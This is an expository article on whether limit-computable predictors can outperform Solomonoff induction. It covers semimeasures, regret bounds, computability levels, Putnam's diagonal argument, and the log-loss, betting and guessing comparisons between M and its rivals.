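# Whether limit-computable predictors can outperform Solomonoff induction

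## What are Solomonoff induction and limit-computable prediction?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts with the weighted average of those that fit. Its total loss on a sequence exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant, however long the sequence runs. But no computer can carry out the method. A program can only produce a series of guesses that converge on its predictions, with no indication of when a guess is close. Functions that a program can approach in this way are *limit-computable*. Many other predictors are also limit-computable, so one of them might predict better than Solomonoff induction.

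Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher trained in physics, set out the basic idea in a technical report of November 1960, according to his obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011). The journal version, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), proposed four models of prediction but, according to its abstract, gave few rigorous results about them. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970, and modern accounts use Levin's definitions.

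### Sequences, predictors and measures

The data are bits that arrive one at a time. Using bits loses little generality, since we can encode prices, temperatures or text in binary. A *predictor* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next bit after any finite string of bits. If x is the string so far, x0 is x followed by a 0, and x1 is x followed by a 1.

Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities gives a probability for a whole string. For example, a predictor that always gives probability 2/3 to a 1 gives the string 110 the probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. The resulting function is a *measure*, meaning that it gives the empty string probability 1 and that, for any string x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to that of x. Dividing recovers the predictions from a measure μ, since the predicted probability of a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x). Sterkenburg (2026) points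 out in *Solomonoff Induction* that predictors and measures are therefore two ways of writing the same thing, provided that the measure gives every string positive probability. The simplest case is the uniform measure, which gives each string of length n the probability 2^-n and corresponds to predicting a fair coin.

Solomonoff's theory needs a *semimeasure*, which is like a measure except that x0 and x1 may together have less probability than x. The difference is the probability that the sequence stops after x. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, proved that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over the set of all finite and infinite sequences. Prediction still works by division, but the probabilities of the two possible next bits may add up to less than 1.

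### Solomonoff's M

The theory centers on a semimeasure called M, which is defined using *monotone machines*. A monotone machine is a computer that reads its input bits from left to right, writes its output bits from left to right and never erases what it has written. A *universal* monotone machine can imitate any other monotone machine. Its input begins with a code for the machine to imitate, and the rest is that machine's input.

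Now let coin flips supply the input. M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output starts with x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|,

where |p| is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal for x if the machine, after reading it, has written at least the whole of x, and would not have done so with the last bit of the program missing. This condition prevents double counting. Each program of ten bits contributes 2^-10, or 1/1024, because that is the chance of ten coin flips spelling it out.

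M assigns higher probability to strings with a pattern. A fair coin produces a string of a million zeros with probability 2^-1,000,000, but if some 30-bit program prints zeros forever, M gives that string a probability of at least 2^-30. A string without regularities has no program much shorter than itself, so M does not give it a much higher probability than the coin does.

M is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs print x and then stop, or compute forever without printing another bit. The predicted probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x). For example, suppose that M(x) is 12/1024, M(x1) is 9/1024 and M(x0) is 2/1024. Then M predicts a 1 with probability 3/4 and a 0 with probability 1/6, and the remaining 1/12 belongs to programs that print nothing after x. *Normalised M* rescales the probabilities of the two bits at each step so that they sum to 1. In this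 example, they become 9/11 and 2/11. Gács and Vitányi report that the missing probability bothered Solomonoff, who had a long technical argument with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay in defence of normalising.

There is a second way to build M. Consider all semimeasures that are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that for each string some program produces ever better lower bounds that approach its probability. There are only countably many programs, so one can list these semimeasures as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Give each a positive weight w, with the weights summing to at most 1, and form the mixture

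ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

A common choice of weight is 2^-K(ν), where K(ν), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor because the coin-flip sum is also a mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Every input to the universal machine consists of a code for some machine and an input for that machine, so the terms of the sum can be grouped by machine to give such a mixture. Any two of these mixtures with lower semicomputable weights contain each other as components, so each is at least a fixed fraction of the other.

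Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) sharpened this in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* by showing that, except for the value at the empty string, every coin-flip M exactly equals some mixture of this kind, and every such mixture exactly equals the coin-flip M of some universal machine. We can therefore picture M as a two-stage process, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests. First, a set of probabilistic laws is picked at random, with simple laws more likely, and then those laws generate the data.

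M's most important property, dominance, follows from its mixture form. A semimeasure P *dominates* a semimeasure Q if there is a constant c above 0 such that P(x) is at least c × Q(x) for every string x. A mixture dominates each of its components, with the component's weight as c, because the other terms in the sum are never negative. So M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including every computable measure.

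The constant depends on the choice of universal machine. For any two fixed machines, the difference between the complexities they assign to an object has a bound that holds for all objects, so much of the theory ignores the choice. But this bound can be large. Sterkenburg stresses that, for a given string, one can make the difference arbitrarily large by choosing a suitable pair of machines.

### Log loss and the regret bound

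Comparing predictors requires a score. *Log loss* at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. The loss on a string is the sum over its steps. Hay argues that this is the appropriate measure of a prediction's error. Under log loss, forecasters expect to do best when they state the probabilities they actually believe. Squared error also has this property, but log loss has the added convenience of turning a statement about steps into a statement about whole strings.

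M's total log loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x). For example, if x is 110, M's probabilities for the bits that occurred are M(1)/M(empty string), M(11)/M(1) and M(110)/M(11). The sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of their product, where each numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator. Since M(empty string) is 1, the product is M(110). The same cancellation works for strings of any length.

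*Regret* is one predictor's log loss minus another's on the same sequence. Let ξ be a mixture and ν a component with weight w. The regret of ξ against ν on the string x is

−log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ ν(x) = −log₂ (ξ(x)/ν(x)) ≤ −log₂ w,

where the last step holds because ξ(x) is at least w × ν(x). That is the whole proof. It assumes nothing about where the data come from, and it holds for every string of every length.

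Suppose the component has weight w = 2^-10. Then the mixture's loss exceeds the component's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If the component predicts every bit correctly with certainty, its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits. Each step at which the mixture gives the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss, so there are at most ten such steps, even in an infinite sequence. Hutter (2007) proved a related bound in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. The amounts by which the mixture's probability for the true bit falls short of 1, summed over all steps, total at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, which is about 6.9 here.

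The bound is just as useful when nobody can predict the data with certainty. If the component gives probability 0.9 to a 1 at every step, and 900 of 1,000 bits are ones, the component loses about 469 bits, the mixture loses at most 479, and a predictor that treats the data as fair coin flips loses 1,000.

The mixture learns by Bayesian updating. After each bit, it multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the bit, then rescales the weights. The components that predict best gain weight until they largely determine the mixture's predictions. A component's initial weight limits how much extra loss the mixture can incur relative to that component. For M, which gives each component ν an initial weight of 2^-K(ν), the total extra log loss relative to ν is at most K(ν) bits, up to a constant.

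The inequality limits how far M can fall behind any component of the mixture. M may well outperform a given component, since another component may do better on the same sequence. The argument gives no bound relative to a predictor outside the mixture, because such a predictor has no weight in it.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound compares M with rival predictors. Solomonoff's best-known result, published in 1978, compares M with the truth, on the assumption that some computable measure μ generates the data. In the form that appears in Hutter (2005), *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the theorem reads

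Σₜ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

Here x is the string before step t, M(0|x) and μ(0|x) are the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0 after x, and E is the average over sequences that μ generates. O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. The left side is the sum of M's expected squared errors over infinitely many steps. Because the right side is finite, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with μ-probability 1.

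The proof uses domination again. Because M(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) × μ(x), up to a constant factor, the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The expected value of this logarithm under μ is a sum of one term per step, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error at that step. The total expected squared error is therefore at most half the bound on the logarithm, which proves the theorem.

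If μ takes 100 bits to describe, for example, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, ignoring the constant. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of steps with errors that large is below 3,500, out of infinitely many. The theorem does not determine when those steps occur.

The class of computable measures is very wide and includes mixtures of order and chance. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. Without prior information that the sequence has this form, M's predictions approach 1/2 at the odd positions and certainty about the right digit at the even ones. Normalised M also satisfies the theorem, with a smaller constant. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, chose his normalisation method to minimise that constant.

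If μ is not computable, K(μ) has no finite value, so the theorem gives no bound. The regret bound still holds because it does not depend on a true measure.

### Three levels of computability

M is incomputable, but there are different kinds of incomputability, and the comparison between M and its rivals depends on them.

A function is *computable* if some program, given any desired precision, halts with an answer that precise. For example, the square root of 2 is computable because a program can calculate any number of correct digits, such as fifty, and then halt.

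*Lower semicomputable* functions, which older papers call "enumerable", come with a weaker guarantee. Some program produces lower bounds that keep improving and approach the value, but nobody can tell from the bounds how far they are from it. M(x) is lower semicomputable because, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-|p| to a running total each time a program p finishes printing x. The total only grows, and it approaches M(x). But at any point, a short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x and raise the total by a large amount.

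A function is *limit-computable* if some program produces guesses that converge to its value. The guesses may move up or down on the way, so they no longer provide lower bounds. Such functions are also called "approximable" or "anytime computable". The second name comes from anytime algorithms, which a user can interrupt at any point to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know how long is enough.

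The halting problem shows how the levels differ. The task is to say whether a given program p eventually halts or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this correctly for every p. However, a program can guess the answer correctly in the limit. It starts with the guess "does not halt", runs p, and changes the guess to "halts" if p ever halts. The guess changes at most once and is correct from some point on. But while the guess is still "does not halt", an observer cannot tell from it whether p will run forever or halt later.

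If the answer is written as 1 for "halts" and 0 for "does not halt", the guesses can only go up, so the function is lower semicomputable as well as limit-computable. If 1 instead means "runs forever" and 0 means "halts", the guesses start at 1 and may drop to 0. This function is still limit-computable, but it cannot be lower semicomputable. If it were, one could solve the halting problem by running p while also computing the lower bounds for p. Eventually, either p would halt or the bounds would pass 1/2, which would prove that p never halts.

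A third function takes two programs and returns 1 if exactly one of them halts, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that approximates it by running both programs can change its guess from 0 to 1 when one halts, then back to 0 if the other halts too. No algorithm can produce lower bounds or upper bounds that always converge to the function's value, so the function is only limit-computable.

### The halting oracle

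A *halting oracle* is a hypothetical device that determines, for any program, whether it halts. A function is limit-computable exactly when an ordinary program with access to a halting oracle can compute it. Logicians call this equivalence the limit lemma, and using it often makes proofs about limit-computability shorter.

Suppose first that a program produces guesses that converge to some value. Someone with a halting oracle can find a guess within 0.01 of that value, even though the guesses alone don't show when they are close enough. They take the current guess and write a program that searches the later guesses and halts if it finds one more than 0.01 away. Then they ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it doesn't, every later guess is within 0.01 of the current one, so the current guess is close enough and they can stop. If it does, they move on to the next guess and ask again.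 This procedure must end because the guesses converge.

For the other half, suppose a program computes a function using a halting oracle. An ordinary program can simulate it in stages. At stage k, whenever the original program queries the oracle about a program q, the simulation runs q for k steps and uses the answer "halts" if q has halted by then and "does not halt" otherwise. Some of these answers may be wrong in early stages. But a computation that finishes makes only finitely many queries, so from some stage onwards the simulation answers all of them correctly and its output settles on the right value. If the function takes real values, the simulation computes approximations at many precisions in each stage and outputs the finest one that is consistent with all the coarser ones. These outputs converge to the true value.

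Leike and Hutter note that the limit-computable functions are the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach at all, so they require any ideal model of learning to be at least limit-computable. An ideal beyond that level would be useless even as something to approximate.

### M among the limit-computable predictors

The predictions of M are limit-computable, but they are neither lower nor upper semicomputable. M(x) itself is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate it with estimates that never decrease. A prediction is the ratio M(xb)/M(x), and the estimate of this ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of M(xb) and M(x) increase.

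M is therefore at a higher level than the computable predictors, against which its regret is always bounded, but it has no general guarantee against other predictors at its own level. Wyeth (2026) states in *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* that, over the long run, M nearly beats every computable predictor but does not beat every limit-computable one. The next questions are which limit-computable predictors do better than M, on what sequences, and by how much.

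## How computable are Solomonoff's predictions, and why can no computable predictor replace them?

A program can approximate M's predictions, but its output doesn't show when the approximation is close. A computable predictor with M's guarantee of bounded regret against every computable predictor would be far more useful. No such predictor exists, and the proof of this is older than Solomonoff's theory.

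### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades on an inductive logic, a formal system for calculating how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Its simplest case amounts to predicting bits. Bit i is 1 when the i-th object has some property, and the degree of confirmation is the probability that the next object has it.

Hilary Putnam argued in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979; first published 1963) that no definition of degree of confirmation could be adequate. He wrote the paper in the mid-1950s (Sterkenburg, *Universal Prediction*, 2018). Putnam wrote that if Carnap's project succeeded, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)."

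No method of prediction has both of the properties Putnam wanted. The first is that the method eventually detects any computable pattern, so that its probability for the correct next bit rises above 1/2 and stays there. The second is that the method is computable, or nearly so.

In its modern form, the proof uses any computable predictor P to construct an infinite sequence of bits. The first step is to compute the probability that P gives to a 1 as the first bit. If this is above 1/2, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The same rule sets each later bit, using P's probability for a 1 given the bits before it. P therefore gives every bit in the sequence a probability of at most 1/2.

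P therefore loses at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, because P is, so some other computable predictor gives every bit of the sequence probability 1 and loses nothing. After n steps, P's regret against that predictor is at least n bits.

Laplace's rule of succession, one of the family of methods Carnap studied, shows how simple the resulting sequence can be. After k ones in n bits, the rule gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Both values of the first bit have probability 1/2, so the construction picks 1. The rule then gives a 1 the probability 2/3, so the construction picks 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, and the pattern repeats, producing 101010…. The rule misses this pattern because it counts the ones and ignores their order. It loses about 1,005 bits on the first 1,000, slightly more than the 1,000 lost by a predictor that treats the data as fair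 coin flips. A better predictor would handle this sequence easily, but the construction would then produce a different sequence for that predictor.

The proof has a small gap because a program can compute P's probabilities only to finite precision, so it may be unable to tell whether one is exactly 1/2. Hutter closes the gap by using approximations. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, P assigns each chosen bit a probability of at most 0.51, and its total loss over 1,000 steps is at least 971 bits. If the permitted error instead halves at every step, the total loss after n steps is at least n − 0.06 bits.

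M does much better on the same sequence. Its total loss is at most the length of a program that prints the sequence, and such a program needs only P's code and a short routine for choosing the bits. If the program is 10,000 bits long, M never loses more than 10,000 bits, whereas P has lost about that much after 10,000 steps and its loss keeps growing.

Putnam's examples did not persuade Carnap. One was a law on which the prime-numbered positions all hold the same symbol, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws that make the next symbol depend on a fixed number of preceding ones. A computable method can learn every deterministic law of that kind, since a program can list them all. But it succeeds only because it ignores all other computable patterns, so it doesn't help someone who wants a universal predictor.

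Putnam thought the fault lay with Carnap's use of probabilities. He proposed instead to accept, at each point, the earliest hypothesis anyone has suggested that fits all the data so far. This method eventually settles on the true computable hypothesis, provided that someone suggests it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, draws on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues to object that the method's success depends on the supply of hypotheses. No computable process supplies all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. If the supply is computable, so is the whole method, and one can build a computable sequence that contradicts its prediction at every step. The diagonal argument therefore applies to all computable methods, whether or not they use probabilities.

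### How Levin's semimeasures escape the argument

An obvious candidate for a universal predictor is a mixture of all the computable measures. The mixture dominates each of them, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. If a program could list the computable measures, one could compute the mixture to any precision by adding up enough terms, so no program can list them.

The same difficulty arises with ordinary computable functions. Suppose a program could list every function that some program computes for all whole numbers, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable for every n, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce such a list. A program can list all programs, however, because programs are finite strings of symbols. This list leads to no contradiction, because some programs run forever on some inputs.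 If fₙ is now the function computed by the n-th program, and the m-th program computes g, then the equation g(m) = g(m) + 1 just means that the program for g never halts on m.

Levin took the corresponding step for measures. Every monotone machine fed with coin flips gives a semimeasure, even if it sometimes stops printing. A program can therefore list all monotone machines without checking which ones print forever. The resulting semimeasures are exactly the lower semicomputable ones, with repetitions.

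Up to a constant factor, M is a mixture of all the semimeasures on this list. It is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it dominates. Sterkenburg suggests treating this as the main reason for introducing semimeasures.

Putnam's construction fails against M because choosing the next bit requires establishing that M gives it a low probability, and lower bounds can only establish that a probability is high. Lower bounds would be enough if M were a measure. The probabilities of all strings of a given length would then add up to 1, so lower bounds for the other strings would give an upper bound for the one of interest. Hutter uses this fact to show that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. If M lost no probability, it would be a measure and hence computable, and Putnam's argument would apply to it. M must therefore lose some probability to be universal within this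 class.

### Why the predictions are harder to compute than M

A predictor has to supply the probability of the next bit given the earlier ones, M(xb)/M(x). For a computable measure, a program can compute both numbers and divide them. But if it has only lower bounds on the two numbers, their ratio need not be a lower bound on the true ratio.

For example, suppose that the programs found so far contribute 8/1024 to M(x), of which 6/1024 comes from programs that continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is 6/8, or 3/4. Then another program adds 4/1024 to M(x0), and therefore to M(x), which lowers the estimate to 6/12, or 1/2. A later program adds 4/1024 to M(x1), and therefore to M(x), which raises the estimate to 10/16, or 5/8.

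This shows only that one method of approximation fails to produce lower bounds for the predictions. Leike and Hutter first proved that every method fails, and Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, which goes as follows.

Suppose some program produces lower bounds that converge to M's predictions. We can run it on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until, for one of them, the lower bound on the probability of another 1 rises above 1/2. The search must succeed because an endless run of ones is a computable sequence, so the probability M gives to another 1 converges to 1. Once a lower bound is above 1/2, the probability itself must be too. We then write a 0 after that string instead of another 1.

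We then repeat the search, adding ones after the 0 until the probability of another 1 is provably above 1/2, and write another 0. This search must also succeed, because the string so far followed by endless ones is computable too. Repeating the procedure forever gives a sequence of ones interrupted by infinitely many zeros.

The sequence is computable, since every search ends. M gives each of these zeros a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than one bit at each of them, and its total loss is infinite. But M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so the program assumed at the start cannot exist.

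The proof relies on being able to stop a search once a bound passes 1/2. If a program's guesses only converge, the search can't stop when a guess passes 1/2, because a guess of 0.6 may later fall to 0.3. The argument therefore rules out lower semicomputable predictions but not limit-computable ones.

Sterkenburg points out that this is essentially Putnam's original argument. Putnam asked only that, for any true computable rule, one could compute how many more confirming observations would push the next probability above 1/2. His methods did not have to be fully computable, and lower semicomputable predictions would meet his condition through the search just described.

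Leike and Hutter instead used a known sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, yet M's probabilities for the repeats do not converge to 1. They defined a rival that copies M's predictions at the odd positions and predicts the repeats with certainty. If M's predictions were lower semicomputable, this rival would be a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M would dominate it and M's regret against it would be bounded. But that regret equals M's total loss on the repeated bits, which is infinite on this sequence. M's predictions are therefore not lower semicomputable.

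No program can produce upper bounds that converge to each prediction either. If one could, multiplying these bounds along a string x would give upper bounds that converge to M(x). Together with the lower bounds on M(x), these would make M computable.

### Normalised M and the measure mixture

Since the missing probability causes so much trouble, one might hope to do better by removing it. There are two established ways to do so. Solomonoff's normalisation starts by giving the empty string probability 1 and then sets, for each bit b,

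M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) × M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Normalising M gives a measure that keeps the ratio between M(x0) and M(x1) at every step. Suppose that M(0) is 0.4, M(1) is 0.5, M(10) is 0.1 and M(11) is 0.3. Then M_norm(1) is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and M_norm(11) is 0.3/0.4 of that, or about 0.42. Normalising never lowers the probability of a string, because at each step it divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), which is at least as large. M_norm therefore dominates everything that M dominates.

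Unlike M, M_norm is not lower semicomputable. If it were, it would be computable, because it is a measure, and Putnam's construction would then give a computable sequence that it fails to predict. But M_norm is still limit-computable, since it consists of sums, products and ratios of limit-computable quantities.

The other way is to discard every program whose output stops. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture and define it as

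M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy), as n goes to infinity,

where the sum runs over all strings y of length n. Each sum is the probability that the machine prints x and then at least n more bits. As n grows, more of the programs that eventually stop drop out, and in the limit only those that print forever remain. Dividing M̄ by the constant M̄(empty string) turns it into a measure. M_norm is different, because a program that prints x and stops some time later still contributes to M_norm(x).

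Leike and Hutter's classification of the four functions is as follows.

| | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation, given the string so far |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| Normalised M | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Measure mixture | Upper semicomputable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| Normalised measure mixture | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

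The table's results for M and normalised M are the best possible, whichever universal machine defines M. For example, none of the limit-computable entries is lower or upper semicomputable. For the measure mixture and its normalised form, Leike and Hutter proved that the results are the best possible, but only for some universal machines.

The measure mixture is harder to compute because it depends on whether programs print forever. Running a program for finitely many steps can confirm that it has printed x, but not that it will never stop printing. A halting oracle can determine whether a program will print at least n more bits for any particular n, but it cannot directly determine this for all n at once.

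To turn this into a proof, Leike and Hutter built a special universal machine. Take a list of programs and ask whether the n-th one halts on every input. No limit-computable method can answer this correctly for every n, even though such a method may change its answer finitely many times. Let pₙ be a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs the n-th program on one input after another and prints another zero each time that program halts. The output of pₙ is infinite exactly when the n-th program halts on every input.

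The special machine runs pₙ when its input begins with n + 1 ones and a zero. When the input begins with 00, it passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. When the input begins with 01, it does the same but swaps all zeros and ones in the output, so the ordinary machine contributes equally to the probabilities of any string and its bitwise complement.

For n = 2, the program p₂ starts by printing 1110, and coin flips select it with probability 1/16. If p₂ prints forever, M̄(1110) exceeds M̄(0001) by 1/16, and if it stops, the two are equal. So if we had guesses that converged to both values, we could turn them into guesses that converge to the right answer about the second program on the list. The same method would work for every n, which is impossible, so M̄ is not limit-computable for this machine.

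M avoids the problem because it counts p₂, which prints 1110, whether or not the program later stops. M and normalised M therefore meet the requirement that an ideal be limit-computable, but the measure mixture does not for at least some machines. Leike (2016) repeats this requirement in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

### Does computability favour M over its rivals?

M belongs to a large class of predictors and dominates all of them, but Sterkenburg objects to calling it the best possible predictor on that basis, because the class is an odd one to choose. The class is defined by the lower semicomputability of the underlying semimeasures, whereas forecasters use the predictions. M is not among the predictors whose predictions are lower semicomputable. It is among those whose predictions are limit-computable, but it is not optimal in that class, because Putnam's argument also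 works there with a halting oracle.

Sterkenburg argues that M could be called unsatisfactory in both universality and computability just as well as it could be called the best available compromise between them. The case for M would be stronger if its predictions were easier to approximate than those of its limit-computable rivals, but the classification does not support this. With either M or a rival, a forecaster has to act on the current estimate without knowing how far off it is.

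M still has one advantage on data that have already arrived. Its total loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x), so every lower bound for M(x) gives an upper bound for the loss. A program can verify, for example, that this loss is at most 40 bits. But a rival that dominates M with a known constant c shares this advantage, since its loss is at most M's loss plus log₂(1/c). Normalised M is one such rival, with c equal to 1. M has no computability advantage over a limit-computable rival in predicting the next bit.

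## What would count as beating Solomonoff induction?

Computability is no reason to prefer M to its limit-computable rivals, so we have to compare them by how well they predict. The four common measures of this are total log loss, money won by betting, the number of correct guesses, and convergence to the true probabilities. A predictor can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Three games show the differences. In each, M plays against a computable rival. Both see the same bits one at a time and act before each bit arrives. The bits can form any sequence, including one that no program could produce.

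- In the log-loss game, both players state a probability for the next bit, and the lower total log loss wins.
- In the betting game, both start with one dollar and bet any part of their money on the next bit at even odds. They can't go into debt.
- In the guessing game, both must call 0 or 1. A correct call wins a dollar and a wrong one loses a dollar. Debts are allowed.

The rival can lead M by at most a constant in the log-loss game and by at most a constant factor in the betting game, but its lead in the guessing game can grow without limit.

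### Log loss and betting

The result for log loss is the regret bound, with a constant set by the rival's weight in the mixture. The forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* stresses that the bound also applies to a human player, even in an uncomputable universe that favours the human, as long as the human's predictions are computable. A rival's program could include a list of the next thousand bits and gain about a thousand bits on M. But the list makes the program longer and its weight smaller, and the gain stops when the list runs out.

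The betting game is equivalent to the log-loss game. A player who assigns probability p to the next bit being 1 can bet the fraction p of their money on 1 and the rest on 0. At even odds, this multiplies their money by 2p if the bit is 1 and by 2(1 − p) if it is 0. A player who starts with $1 therefore has 2^n × P(x) dollars after a string x of n bits, where P is the measure that corresponds to their predictions. Every strategy that avoids debt can be written this way, and each one-bit reduction in log loss doubles the player's final amount.

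Betting also gives an intuitive proof of the bound. M corresponds to an investor who divides the dollar among all the strategies in the mixture, in proportion to their weights, and bets each share according to its strategy. If the rival's share is 1/1024 of a dollar, that share alone guarantees the investor at least 1/1024 of the rival's fortune.

The bound limits the ratio of the two fortunes but does not limit their difference, so the gap in dollars can still be enormous. In the earlier example, the rival that gives a 1 probability 0.9 loses about 469 bits on 1,000. It ends with about 2^531 dollars, while M is guaranteed only 2^521.

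The result also holds against some rivals that are not computable, and at odds other than even. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) describes the strategies whose capital a program can approximate from below, at odds that are fair under any computable measure μ. Betting with M yields capital M(x)/μ(x), and no strategy in this class can beat that by more than a constant factor.

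However, these guarantees cover only the total over all bits. Suppose again that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and that only the even bits matter. A computable rival that predicts the repeats with certainty has zero log loss on them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that on some such sequences the probabilities that normalised M gives to the wrong even bits have an infinite sum, so its log loss on the even bits is also infinite. The regret bound still holds because M does better than the rival on the odd bits. That advantage would matter little if the odd bits were inputs and the even bits were labels to learn. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point to a remedy, a variant of M that takes the inputs as given instead of predicting them. Its errors on the labels have a finite sum.

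### The sequence that always contradicts M

The guessing game requires a rule for turning M's probabilities into guesses. The obvious rule is to guess the more likely bit, or 1 if there is a tie. If each bit of the sequence is the opposite of M's guess, M is wrong every time and is n dollars in debt after n rounds.

One very simple rival always predicts 0, and another always predicts 1. Exactly one of them is right in each round, so after every round at least one of them has been right at least half the time, though not necessarily the same one throughout.

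M's log loss on this sequence is nevertheless close to the best that any computable predictor can achieve. As in Putnam's construction, M assigns each bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss over n steps is at least n bits. But M dominates the fair-coin measure, because the universal machine can run a program that copies its input to its output. If this program is c bits long, M assigns every string of n bits a probability of at least 2^-(n + c). Its loss is therefore between n and n + c bits, whereas a predictor that assigns every bit a probability of 1/2 loses exactly n.

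These facts are compatible because M's probabilities approach 1/2. Suppose c is 10. Whenever M gives the true bit a probability of 0.4 or less, it loses at least 1.32 bits, which is 0.32 more than the coin predictor loses. This can happen at most 31 times in the infinite sequence. After that, M's calls are still wrong, but its probabilities get ever closer to 1/2.

The sequence can't be computable, since M makes only finitely many wrong predictions on any computable sequence. In fact, it is *Martin-Löf random* for a fair coin, meaning it passes every effective statistical test for having come from one. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (2008) gives an equivalent definition in terms of betting: a sequence is random if the best strategy that a program can approximate from below wins only a bounded amount on it. M is such a strategy, and its capital never exceeds one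 dollar on this sequence. Random sequences contain zeros and ones in equal proportions in the long run, so both simple rivals are right about half the time.

The game turns tiny differences in probability into whole dollars, and real decisions often do something similar because the options can't be divided. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. With the losses he assigns, the better choice switches when the probability of rain passes 1/8. This is a reply to the objection that the game is unfair to M because M's probabilities correctly express uncertainty about the next bit.

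A stronger reply is that every deterministic guesser loses every round on some sequence, since the same construction works against any rule for making calls. For example, the player who always calls 0 loses every round on a sequence of ones. So no deterministic guesser can match all its rivals on every sequence, and the guessing game gives no reason to replace M with another deterministic guesser.

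### Randomised guessing

A guesser can avoid this problem by randomising its calls, provided that the sequence can't depend on the current random choice. The simplest method is to call 1 with the probability that normalised M gives it. On the hostile sequence, the expected number of wrong calls is then at most about n/2 + 3.5 if c is 10. But this method can make more errors than a fixed rule. If 90% of the bits are ones, in no particular order, always calling 1 is wrong 10% of the time, while calling 1 at random 90% of the time is wrong 18% of the time.

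A better method chooses among strategies according to their past success. Each computable strategy starts with a weight, which shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the strategy predicts wrongly. In each round, the player picks a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and copies its prediction. This is the multiplicative weights method from *prediction with expert advice*, the theory of how to predict any sequence nearly as well as the best of several advisers.

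A guesser can keep its log loss within a constant of any computable strategy's, but it cannot do the same for its expected number of wrong calls, even if the only strategies are "always 0" and "always 1". Suppose the bits come from a fair coin. Every guesser is wrong T/2 times on average in T rounds. The better of the two strategies in hindsight is wrong less often on average, because zeros and ones rarely come out exactly equal. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) uses this argument to show that any guesser's worst-case regret is at least √(T/2π), minus a small constant. An algorithm due to Thomas Cover matches this up to a constant. The regret is about 40 wrong calls in 10,000 rounds and about 400 in a million.

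More strategies make the regret larger. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the unavoidable regret with K strategies and T rounds is about √(½ T ln K) when K and T are both large. For a thousand strategies and a million rounds, this is about 1,860 more wrong predictions than the best strategy makes. Multiplicative weights achieves this regret up to a constant factor.

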